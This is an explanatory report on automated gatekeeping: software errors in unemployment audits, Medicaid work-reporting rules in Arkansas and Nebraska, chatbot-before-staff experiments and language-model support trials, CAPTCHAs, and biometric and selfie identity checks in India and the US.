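Unemployment insurance can be used to study claims software because every state runs its own program and has to audit it. Each week, state auditors reinvestigate a random sample of paid and refused claims and record any payment errors and who was responsible. *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* (Young, Compton and colleagues, 2023) uses these audits from all 50 states between 2002 and 2018, when the share of audited claims filed electronically rose from 10% to 72%. The agency was wholly or partly responsible for an error in 7.34% of audited claims.

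Young and colleagues scored the complexity of each state's programme by counting how many of five rules it had, including a waiting period before payments start and extra money for claimants with dependents. Each rule gives the agency something more to find out or calculate.

Where the rules were simple, the error rate was about the same whether few or many people filed electronically. Where the rules were complex, it was about 2.5 times as high when electronic filing was common as when it was rare. Complexity made no difference to the error rate where few people filed electronically.

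In these data, electronic filing neither improved nor reduced the accuracy of simple programmes. Young and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, a standard federal data system was associated with fewer overpayments, and in the other, filing by telephone reduced errors affecting unemployed women.

This evidence is weaker than the Indiana study's because states chose when and how to move online. Young and colleagues suggest three explanations. The software may not follow the law accurately, nobody may update it when the rules change, or states that spent money on computers may have cut experienced staff, in which case people would be making the extra mistakes. The audit data don't show which is right because they record how a claim arrived, and a caseworker may have decided a claim that arrived online.

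Errors in these audits include both overpayments and underpayments, so a higher error rate does not mean that claimants lost money overall. Simplifying the rules would not always help claimants. One of the five rules lets people who fail the usual earnings test qualify on more recent wages, and the number of states with it rose from 14 to 37 over the period. The rule adds a possible source of software errors, but without it some low-paid workers would get no benefit.

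### Arkansas and the online work report

In 2018 Arkansas became the first state to take Medicaid away from people who did not report enough work. The rule began with adults aged 30 to 49, who had to complete 80 hours a month of work, training, volunteering or similar activity unless they were exempt. At first they could report only through an online portal, which shut down from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night. Anyone who did not meet the requirement for three months in a year lost coverage until the next January. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the programme in March 2019.

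The state's figures counted people who had not reported, whether or not they had worked. To find out who had worked, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) surveyed nearly 6,000 low-income adults by telephone for *Medicaid Work Requirements*. They compared Arkansans in the affected age group with younger and older ones, and with people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. The uninsured share of the affected group rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, while employment did not rise measurably. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, and about a third had heard nothing about the policy.

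The 95% figure covers everyone subject to the rule, and the share was probably lower among those who lost coverage. But CBPP has calculated that the 18,000 people removed were nearly a quarter of those subject to the rule. If only about 5% fell short, most of the people removed must have been eligible, even if everyone who fell short was among them. The survey relied on people's own reports of their hours, and some may have exaggerated, but only exaggeration on a very large scale would overturn the result.

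Indiana made an existing check harder to pass. Arkansas added a new one, and some people failed it without knowing it existed, which is a clear example of learning costs. A better portal would not have helped people who had never heard of the check, but a simpler way to report might have helped those who had.

### Checking work by computer in 2027

The 2025 federal budget law extends Medicaid work requirements to most of the country. Adults who qualify under the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, which 41 states (counting Washington, DC) have adopted, must work, study or do community service for 80 hours a month unless they are exempt. The income limit for a single person is $22,025 in 2026, according to *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* (2026), a chart by Families USA, which campaigns for wider health coverage.

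All states were due to begin on 1 January 2027. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the Trump administration said they could wait until July before dropping anyone from Medicaid. States have until 11 December to choose.

The federal government projects that 15% of enrollees will lose coverage under the Medicaid work requirement, 9% because they do not meet it and 6% because of administrative barriers, according to a summary of the federal rule by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Administrative barriers would therefore account for two in five of the people who lose coverage. The Congressional Budget Office expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

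The main defence against a repeat of Arkansas is to check automatically whether people meet the work rule, so that most never have to report anything. CMS (2026), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, announced $200 million in grants to states and said technology vendors had committed more than $600 million in support to help update state systems. Nebraska is the first test, having introduced the rule on 1 May 2026, eight months ahead of the deadline. The rule covers about 70,000 people there, and the state expected to clear 72% of them using existing databases, including medical claims and data held by credit-rating agencies, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. The state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, later put the figure at 74%, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick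 in*.

That would spare about 50,000 people any extra work, a large gain from automation. Another 18,000 to 20,000 may have to submit proof themselves. Many of them probably have cash jobs, several small employers or their own business, because those earnings are least likely to show up in a database. Nebraska's test is gentler than Arkansas's. Existing members have to show one month of compliance since their last renewal, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*, and do not have to report every month.

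The exemptions add many more rules that the software must apply correctly. Parents of children under 14 are exempt, as are pregnant women and people who are medically frail. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, Nebraska has added temporary exceptions for a county with high unemployment after a plant closure, five counties hit by wildfires and eight hit by storms. To apply these correctly, the state has to know where a person was living and when. People who travel to a hospital for care are also exempt, but a health centre association told the Associated Press that nobody had said how far they must travel, CBS News reports. Young and colleagues found more errors in this kind of programme when claims moved online.

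Early results are mixed. They are also incomplete, because Nebraska is applying the rule to existing members as their renewals fall due, up to June 2027. Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) reports that Gonshorowski expected only about 200 people to lose coverage on 1 August and said staff would review every denial several times. At 200 a month, about 2,400 people would lose coverage in a year, roughly 3% of those affected and far below the federal projection. But Galewitz reports that data from the following months strengthened fears about red tape, with people losing coverage because of paperwork rather than a lack of work.

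New applicants may be harder hit than those figures suggest. *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test* (Grabenstein, 2026) reports that the Health Center Association of Nebraska, which normally enrols about 15 people a month, enrolled none in May. That is one small organisation in one month, but Indiana's food stamp applications also fell most in the first half-year.

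NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes the case of Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old from Omaha who had just learned that he had kidney cancer. A hospital told him that he was no longer insured and that it would cancel his appointments unless he paid for them himself. When he phoned a call centre, a representative said he had not met his work requirement, although someone with cancer may well count as medically frail and therefore be exempt.

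Less frequent renewals seem to have protected Medicaid members in Indiana, where cash aid recipients had to renew every six months. The switch to six-monthly renewals in January will also take away that protection. The comparison is imperfect because cash aid recipients had other reporting duties as well, but Wu and Meyer's results give good reason to expect more frequent renewals to remove more people, including some of those with the greatest need.

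Six states plan to use artificial intelligence to help process documents and match data, CBS News reports, citing KFF, a health policy research organisation. The evidence from Indiana, Arkansas and the unemployment audits does not cover software of that kind. IBM's system in 2007 consisted of web forms, scanned papers and call centres, and the audits end in 2018. A program that reads a blurred payslip correctly could prevent many denials like those Indiana issued over missing papers. It would not help someone who never received the letter asking for the payslip, and a program that misread payslips could repeat the mistake across a whole state.

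States will now start removing people at different times, some in January and some in July, so researchers can compare them much as Wu and Meyer compared counties. The comparison will be less reliable, because states that choose to wait may be those with the weakest computer systems or the most doubts about the policy. In Nebraska and 15 other states, public enrolment figures for this group arrive about six months late, according to Georgetown. Researchers also can't tell from enrolment figures alone how many of the people who left had been working all along. To find out, they will have to survey them, as Sommers and colleagues did, or match their names against payroll records.

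## Experiments with chatbots placed in front of staff

Indiana made several changes at once, but an experiment can vary one thing at a time. Chatbot experiments of this kind come mostly from shops, banks and phone companies, and most study a bot that answers first and passes whatever it cannot solve to staff. Operations researchers call this first stage a gatekeeper, a term that also covers a hospital's triage nurse.

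### Choosing between a bot and a queue

Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, began by asking 400 people about a recent customer service contact. In two rounds of this survey, 77 to 79% of chatbot users got through in under a minute, compared with 24 to 33% of those who dealt with a person. But the chatbots solved only 34 to 42% of the problems, while staff solved 79 to 87%.

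The researchers turned this trade-off into a task with real waiting. Participants chose between a queue for a live agent, who always solved the problem, and a chatbot, which answered at once but failed with a stated probability. If the chatbot failed, they had to queue for the agent anyway. The problems were imaginary, and participants sat through each stage on screen. Each participant made 33 choices with varying odds and times, then went through three of them, which the researchers selected at random. Payment was fixed, so participants' choices affected only how much time they spent.

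In a typical short version, each stage lasted 20 seconds, and going straight to the agent took 40 seconds. A bot that worked half the time also took 40 seconds on average, because the customer spent 20 seconds with the bot and then had an even chance of spending another 40. If the bot worked three times in four, the average fell to 30 seconds, so someone who cared only about average time would always pick the bot.

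Many participants chose the human agent even when the bot was faster on average. In those choices, the share who took the bot was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than expected if participants had cared only about saving time. They chose the bot more often when it was quicker, when it failed less and when the queue after a failure was shorter. Kagan and colleagues call the remaining reluctance to use the bot "gatekeeper aversion".

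To find out what people disliked, the researchers simplified the task. In one version both routes looked identical, nobody mentioned a bot, and the two-stage route always had two stages, so there was no risk. Participants still chose the two-stage route only about 4.4 times in 11, compared with the 5.5 expected if they cared only about time. They seem to dislike being passed on, even when they know exactly how long it will take. Uncertainty put them off further. Labelling the first stage a chatbot made a clear difference only when the researchers doubled all the waits. When the routes differed only in the label, people split almost evenly, with 56 of 113 choosing the human.

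That suggests people avoid the chatbot mostly because of the route to staff and only a little because it is a machine. The chatbot label may matter more in real life, though, since use of the bot fell by another 7 points when research assistants played the live agent in a real chat.

Kagan and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce people's avoidance of the bot. Showing the average total time for each route raised use of the bot by up to 20 points when waits were long, but did little when they were short. A bot that told people when it could not solve a problem attracted more users than one that always offered an answer, right or wrong, but only when waits were short. The researchers then used their results to model a call centre that gave people a slightly shorter queue if the bot had failed to help them. This cut the staff the firm needed by 11.5 to 14.7%, and all three changes together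 cut staffing by up to 19.7%. The model held the average wait for an agent constant, so the firm kept the savings.

### What customers think the bot is for

The participants in those experiments were not dealing with a company they might distrust. In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) studied people dealing with firms, and found that customers rated a service lower when a bot provided it, even if the service was identical. Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues (2023) reported six experiments in *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate*. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), the settings included coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies, and the researchers told some participants that their chatbot was a person.

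Customers believed that the firm had automated to cut its own costs at their expense. When the firm shared the savings through lower prices, the gap between ratings of the bot and the human disappeared. Customers rated the bot higher than the human when it was clearly better, for example when it was much faster and answered every question.

However, a customer who spent an hour getting past the bot gets the same discount as one whose problem it solved in a minute, so the discount does not compensate people in proportion to what they lose. A benefits agency cannot offer a discount at all, because it does not charge a price.

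Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen (2026) ran three experiments with airline and bank customers in *Human Is Gold*. They found that gold and platinum members reacted worse to chatbots than basic customers did, although the outcomes were identical.

Companies often give a bot a name and a face to make it more welcome. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues found in *Blame the Bot* (2022) that this can backfire with angry customers. They analysed 461,689 sessions from 2016 and 2017 with a phone company's chatbot, which had a cartoon portrait and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. Among customers who used angry words, those who addressed the bot by name gave lower ratings. Only 7.5% of sessions had a rating, which the researchers tried to correct for statistically.

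In their next experiment, people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. In the angry version, the company had also kept them on hold and passed them from one representative to another. Angry participants gave "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant" 2.09 stars out of five and a plain "Automated Customer Service Center" 2.58. Calm participants rated the two about equally, and sad ones preferred Jamie. Crolic and colleagues propose that a human-like bot raises expectations and that angry people punish it for falling short. In later experiments, the penalty disappeared when the bot solved the problem or when people had been led to expect less of it.

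These bots were much weaker than those of 2026. In the camera experiment, for example, people picked their problem from drop-down menus. The success rates in Kagan and colleagues' survey are also out of date, but their central result may last longer because participants reacted to the odds of failure and to being transferred, whatever the technology.

### Trials with language models

Replacing an old bot with a language model can clearly benefit customers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an eight-day trial in which a company randomly gave customers either its scripted bot or a language-model agent, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations that ended without staff rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Customers were probably not just giving up, because conversations also had 48% fewer messages and the share of customers who made contact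 again within a day fell from 25.6% to 21.9%.

Within five days, 39.8% of customers who used the new bot had made contact again, compared with 42.7% for the old bot, a smaller gain. The share of conversations in which customers asked for a person hardly changed, at just under 12%. Because both groups started with a bot, the trial cannot show whether either bot was better than going straight to staff.

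The definition of success in such trials also needs checking. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a session counts as automated if the customer does not reply within a time limit, and any later message opens a new session. If a customer leaves to find an account number and replies after the limit, the first session would therefore count as a success and the reply as a new case. Operators who scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them found no significant difference in correctness, which is some reassurance.

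In the Alibaba experiment, which ran for 17 days in August 2024, some workers supervised a language-model agent that handled routine chats, while others handled every chat themselves. The agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats alone. These took about half as long as similar chats with staff, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within a week.

The other 65% went to a person and took longer, on average, than if a person had handled them throughout. They took about 10% longer when the worker chose to step in, 21% longer when software judged the problem beyond the chatbot's ability, and 50% longer when it detected a frustrated customer. (The paper gives the last figure as 41%, but that is a logarithmic estimate that was not converted to a percentage.) Across all routine chats, handling time still fell by about 15%. Repeat contacts did not change significantly in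 the main analysis, but they rose significantly when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

Customers liked the arrangement less than these times would suggest. Ratings of routine chats fell by 0.41 points out of five, and even those that the agent finished alone scored 0.86 lower than similar chats with staff. The researchers attributed this to the agent's manner, but Castelo and colleagues' work suggests that customers who recognised a bot may also have resented it. Chats about non-routine problems became a little shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09, apparently because workers could concentrate on them after handing over the routine chats.

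Alibaba's design was also easier on customers than many others. Each of the agent's chats already had an assigned worker, so customers the agent could not help did not have to join a second queue. Fewer than one chat in ten was routine enough for the agent to attempt.

Staff can be less effective when they take over from a failed bot. Alibaba's workers sent fewer messages and proposed fewer solutions when they took over a bot's chat with a frustrated customer, perhaps because they thought they couldn't save it. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment with 138 staff, in which those who received suggested replies from an AI answered 22% faster. But customers who had just come from a failed bot suspected that the quick replies came from another bot, and their mood improved when staff took longer to answer.

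Having the AI assist staff avoids the extra stage, but it does not help everyone. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an earlier Alibaba experiment with this arrangement, in which three of the five groups of staff replied faster with the AI. One group replied more slowly, and its customers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to make contact again within ten minutes.

### When the bot should let go

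Designers worry about bots that hand users over to staff too readily as well as too late. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test on about 2,700 users of an assistant that had been offering them a person too often. In the new version, the share of replies that offered a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. Actual handovers hardly changed, at 8.20% compared with 8.56%, which the paper presents as evidence that the assistant was not preventing people from reaching staff. This is decent evidence, but a steady total cannot show whether the same sorts of people reached them.

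Voice agents did much worse in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tested them on difficult simulated phone calls. They succeeded in 56.3% of calls with two requests, 34.9% with three and 23.8% with four. The tasks also differed, so the number of requests may not be the only cause of the decline. The agents transferred only 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones to a human, so many simulated callers must have ended the call without getting a solution or reaching a human. The test assumed that the agent could do every task, so a transfer was never the ideal result, but a real caller would want one when the agent was failing. Agents sometimes skipped an action that the caller had already confirmed, and a real customer might then hang up believing that the matter was settled.

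A company may also accidentally change which customers reach staff when it swaps one language model for another. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models had to be before they acted without a human, and found a difference of 38 percentage points between two models in the GPT-5 family. Training the models, or telling them what errors and human reviews cost and giving them more time to reason, largely corrected this. The tests used yes-or-no predictions, which are simpler than a conversation with a customer.

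### Adding up the time

Whether a bot saves its users time depends on a short sum:

average time = time with the bot + chance of failure × (wait for staff + time with staff)

If the queue for staff is no longer than it was before the bot was introduced, a good bot usually saves people time. For example, if going straight to staff takes ten minutes and the bot solves 70% of problems, the bot saves time on average as long as it takes less than seven minutes.

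The queue may change, however. In this invented example, customers used to wait four minutes and spend six with staff. The bot takes five minutes and solves 70% of problems. The last two columns differ only in how long people wait after the bot fails.

| | Straight to staff | Bot first, 4-minute queue | Bot first, 15-minute queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time if the bot solves the problem | n/a | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
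| Time if the bot fails | n/a | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time per customer | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 11.3 minutes |
| Staff time per 1,000 customers | 100 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |

With the longer queue, customers spend 13% more time in total, although the bot solves most cases and staff have 70% less work. Seven in ten customers save five minutes each, while the other three lose 16 minutes each. Most customers would say the bot had helped if the company asked them. Total customer time would break even with a queue of just under 11 minutes.

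A queue could grow like this if the firm cut more staff than the bot replaced. Klarna, a payments company, replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024 and later brought people back, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. In the journal version of *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, Kagan and his co-authors argue that a firm adding a chatbot also has to rethink its staffing and queues.

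Undetected failures add more time. If one in seven of the bot's apparent successes is wrong, and those customers come back, go through the bot again and then reach staff, the average time rises to 9.5 minutes with the short queue, which removes most of the saving, and to 13.9 minutes with the long one. The containment rate for first contacts is still 70%.

This calculation also suggests that gatekeeper aversion can be reasonable. A customer who insists on a person may be accepting a few extra minutes on average to avoid the risk of 26. That makes sense for someone calling during a lunch break, and even more sense for people with unusual problems, whose chance of failure with the chatbot is probably well above the 30% average.

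### What the experiments leave out

Participants in Kagan and colleagues' experiments waited for seconds and had only their time at stake. When the researchers doubled the waits, use of the bot fell by 4.4 points on average, so people may avoid bots more when more is at stake. But we can't infer from an 80-second wait how someone would behave after an hour on hold about a cancelled operation.

Participants also knew the bot's exact odds and that they would eventually get a solution. Real customers have to guess the odds from experience, and only 27% of Gartner's (2026) respondents would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The researchers in the main experiment dropped 174 of their 771 recruits for failing questions about the instructions or giving inconsistent answers. That is sensible in a study of preferences, but some of those people might have the most trouble with a real bot.

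Most of these studies also assume that customers have somewhere else to go. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), by the same three researchers, presents a mathematical model in which customers choose between staff, the bot and giving up, or only the last two if every agent is busy. The model assigns giving up a fixed value. Someone returning a camera might lose the price of the camera by giving up, while someone renewing Medicaid would lose their health insurance.

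None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a bot with staff behind it or a bot without. If a bot without staff failed someone, their wait for staff would never end, so even a small chance of failure could outweigh the time the bot saved everyone else. Field trials would struggle to detect this harm because they usually count it as a success when a customer doesn't come back, and people who have given up don't come back either.

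## Trials of automated identity checks and CAPTCHAs

People often have to pass an automated check before they can reach a form, a chatbot or the queue for staff. Those who fail may never be able to ask for anything. Some checks test whether the user is human, and others whether the user is who they claim to be.

### How the checks work

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out bots, programs that open accounts or buy up tickets much faster than people can. Early CAPTCHAs asked users to type distorted letters. reCAPTCHA, Google's version and by far the most common, now often starts with a box marked "I'm not a robot". When a user ticks it, a script sends data such as cookies and browser details to Google. If nothing looks suspicious, the user passes. Otherwise, they have to pick out certain objects in a set of pictures. A version that Google released in 2018 gives the website a score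 for each visitor, and the website decides whether to let them through or set a puzzle.

In a typical remote identity check, the applicant photographs a driving licence or passport, and software looks for signs of forgery. If the document has a chip, the phone may also read the signed photo stored on it. The applicant then takes a selfie. One program tests whether the camera is filming a live face rather than a printed photo or a recording, and another compares the selfie with the document. The applicant has to pass every step, so either glare on a licence or a mismatched face can lead to a rejection.

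Other systems check a person's identity against a central register. India's Aadhaar system links a 12-digit number to each resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. At a shop that sells subsidised food, the customer presses a finger to a reader, which sends the print to the register to check that it matches the customer's number. The check fails if the connection drops or if years of manual work have worn the print away.

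### Two kinds of error

Matching software produces a similarity score, and the organisation or its supplier chooses the threshold for a match. With the same software and images, a stricter threshold lets in fewer impostors (false acceptances) but risks turning away more genuine people (false rejections).

*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) tested face recognition meant to make a drone obey only its operator. A stricter threshold raised false rejections from 7.3% to 35.1% of video frames. Image quality also mattered, since the system had wrongly rejected only 0.32% of carefully chosen still photos. The test involved a single operator, so the exact figures would not apply to a benefits office.

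A false acceptance costs the organisation money and may harm the person whose identity the impostor used, while a false rejection mostly harms the applicant. A benefits agency spends less when it turns away a real claimant, so an agency that counted only its own losses would set the threshold for accepting a match too high.

### How long CAPTCHAs take, and whether they stop bots

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. They then paid 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each, and compared the results with those of bots in earlier research.

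| Test | Seconds (people) | Accuracy (people) | Seconds (bots) | Accuracy (bots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Pictures (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Pictures (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Sliding puzzle (Geetest) | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The bots were more accurate than people wherever the researchers could compare the two, and faster on everything except reCAPTCHA's pictures, where their time fell within the human range. The comparison is rough because the bots' results came from other researchers' tests on different puzzles. It also understates people's accuracy on distorted text, because the researchers had no answer key for those puzzles and instead measured how often people who saw the same one typed the same thing. Ignoring differences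 in capitalization raised average agreement from 65% to 85%, still well below the bots' accuracy.

Half of the 1,000 people in the main study thought they were testing account forms, and they took 26.7% longer on average to solve the CAPTCHAs than those who knew CAPTCHAs were the task. Solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds with each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, but the dropout rate on real accounts is hard to estimate. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate in the group filling in account forms but raised it by half in the group told to solve CAPTCHAs.

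For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA to the pages where people at the University of California, Irvine, opened computer science accounts or recovered their passwords. Over 13 months, 3,625 people who did not know about the study solved 9,141 challenges. The tick box took 1.85 seconds on average and the picture challenges took 10.4 seconds, for an overall average of 3.53 seconds.

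From this they estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA since 2009. The sum has two parts:

- distorted text, 2009 to 2014: 100 million a day × 9.8 seconds × 5 years = 497 million hours
- tick boxes and pictures, from 2014: 100 million a day × 3.53 seconds × 9 years = 322 million hours

The figure of 100 million comes from a 2010 Google page, and the calculation keeps it constant for 14 years, although use probably grew. The 3.53 seconds comes from a young, technically skilled group, mostly on a fast campus network. The slower times from Mechanical Turk would roughly double the second part. The total is uncertain, but more likely too low than too high. Spread over 100 million people solving one CAPTCHA a day, it comes to about 35 minutes per person per year. That is a small burden for most people, but a larger one for anyone repeatedly shown the picture challenges, which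 blind users cannot solve.

Searles and colleagues also conclude, without enough evidence, that reCAPTCHA provides no security and that its real purpose is to collect data for Google. They value its tracking cookies at $888 billion by assuming that each of 329 billion sessions created a new one, although a cookie normally stays in the browser from one session to the next. A puzzle that bots can solve may still provide some security by slowing down someone who wants to open a million accounts.

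By 2026 the puzzles do little to tell people from software. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built a program that solved all of the reCAPTCHA picture challenges in their tests. Companies now sell AI agents that can operate a web browser, so some automated visitors are acting for real customers, and a puzzle that stopped bots would stop them too. Websites therefore have more reason to rely on hidden scores. Users who pass lose no time, but a person with a low score may not know why the site keeps refusing them.

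### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local shops. Dealers keep some of the grain and sell it elsewhere. Officials hoped fingerprint checks would stop dealers from recording sales to people who had not come to the shop.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a trial of automated identity checks in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The state introduced the checks first in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts and then in the other 45 in May 2017, so a survey early that year could compare places with and without them.

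The checks alone did not reduce the loss of grain, which was about 20% in the areas without them. They made collecting food more costly for the average household. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less than similar households in the comparison areas. The unlinked households tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste.

The checks failed to stop the losses partly because they targeted a rare kind of fraud. At most 3% of ration cards were fake. Dealers often took grain by giving customers less than their full ration, which a fingerprint check can't prevent because it only confirms that the customer was there.

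In July 2017 the state began using the new digital records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. If the records showed that a dealer had grain left over, the state sent less the next month. It also counted leftover grain from earlier months, and by then the average dealer in the 87 sub-districts had more than 7,700 kg unaccounted for, about a month's supply. Many dealers no longer had the grain, and some told customers that there was none. In the first month, an extra 1.6 million people in those sub-districts got nothing.

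Losses fell, but households also received less. Of every 100 kg the government held back over the next four months, about 49 kg came out of what households received. The government's accounts alone would have shown the full 100 kg as a saving. The government suspended the policy after complaints from dealers and customers.

Researchers disagree about these results. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that the randomised part of the study found no fall in corruption. The later fall comes from comparing the same places before and after July 2017, when the rule applied everywhere, and it had largely faded within three months. Drèze and his co-authors describe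 this fall as a recovery of grain that dealers had already taken.

Drèze and his co-authors are right that the trial doesn't show that fingerprint checks reduce corruption. But the digital records gave the state a way to hold dealers to account, and disruption was milder in areas where dealers had only two months of surplus. Muralidharan and colleagues take this as a sign that starting without the old debts might have cut losses and spared households, which is plausible but untested. A smartcard could have produced the same records, so fingerprints may not have been necessary.

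Another trial by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar shows that biometric systems can help the people who use them. *Building State Capacity* studied smartcards that authenticated payments from a public employment scheme in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. The state randomised the roll-out across 158 sub-districts with 19 million people. Wages arrived faster and more predictably, and officials stole less, even though the state only partly implemented the system. The partial implementation may have helped, if people without a working card could still collect their money the old way.

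The checks are now nearly universal in India's ration system, where 99.8% of shops have the electronic devices, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reports that holders of the disabled cards have three months to reactivate them through an electronic identity check. This is better than in Jharkhand in 2017, when the state cancelled cards not linked to Aadhaar as fake without telling the holders, most of whom were real people. But anyone who does not hear about the deadline, or whose fingerprints do not scan, could still lose their rations.

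India required a biometric check for subsidised cooking gas from 1 October 2026, according to Burt's *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (2026). But two weeks later the social justice ministry announced that people could receive benefits from its schemes without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026).

### Testing selfie checks on 3,991 Americans

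The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the US government's sign-in service, Login.gov, tested five commercial identity verification products between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed the results. The 3,991 participants tried the products in random order, using their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie for each one. Every rejection in the table was of a genuine person using their own document.

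| Product (code name) | False rejections | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

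The margin is how far a group's rate could differ from the product's average before the researchers called the product inequitable. A product could pass without treating every group alike, since Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. Three more products came close to the upper limit for people with the darkest skin, a group of only 576, while Hedgehog's errors were spread widely across groups.

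The study probably understates the problem in one respect, because it left out people who quit partway and may have been less comfortable with the technology. It also overstates the problem, because participants did not learn whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again. If a second attempt were independent of the first, only 1.1% of people would fail Marmot's check twice. The true figure must be higher, since a scratched licence or a poor camera will cause the same trouble again.

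Fatima and colleagues did not report how many impostors each product caught, so it is unclear whether Marmot was the best product or just the most lenient. They also did not name the companies. GovExec (2023) reported that GSA's privacy documents listed Incode, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, Jumio, Socure and TransUnion, but the list does not show which company made which product. GSA said it would publish a final report in fiscal 2025 and planned to examine which step caused the most rejections and whether newer phones had fewer. An agency would need those answers to know whether to change its software or its photo instructions.

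### ID.me

American agencies had adopted selfie checks well before GSA ran its test. In 2020 and 2021, criminals used stolen names and Social Security numbers to claim emergency unemployment pay. More than two dozen states hired ID.me, a private company, to verify claimants. People whom its software rejected could join a video call with an ID.me employee, but two congressional panels reported in November 2022 that the company had understated the waits for these calls, which averaged more than four hours in some states.

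The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced in 2021 that taxpayers would need ID.me to use their online accounts. The company had said that it only compared each selfie with the person's own document. In January 2022 its chief executive acknowledged that it also searched for each face in a collection of stored images, to catch people applying under several names. Such searches can also bring honest users under suspicion if they resemble another applicant.

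After protests from members of Congress and civil liberties groups, the IRS dropped the mandatory face scan in February 2022 and let taxpayers choose a live video interview instead. It kept ID.me as its sign-in service.

GSA had been more cautious. According to Biometric Update's *GSA finds bias in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*, GSA found that major commercial products wrongly rejected Black people disproportionately often, and it decided not to use face matching until a rigorous review showed that it could do so fairly. But agencies still had to meet a federal identity standard, which Login.gov did not fully meet until October 2024. Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity* reports that agencies spent nearly $210 million on commercial identity checks and $32.5 million on Login.gov from fiscal 2020 to 2023. Because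 many agencies turned to private companies, GSA's caution probably spared fewer people a face scan than GSA intended.

Agencies now have a government service, Login.gov, that meets the standard. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in March 2025 that Login.gov had completed its pilot of remote identity checks. The Social Security Administration accepts accounts from either Login.gov or ID.me.

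### Who bears the burden

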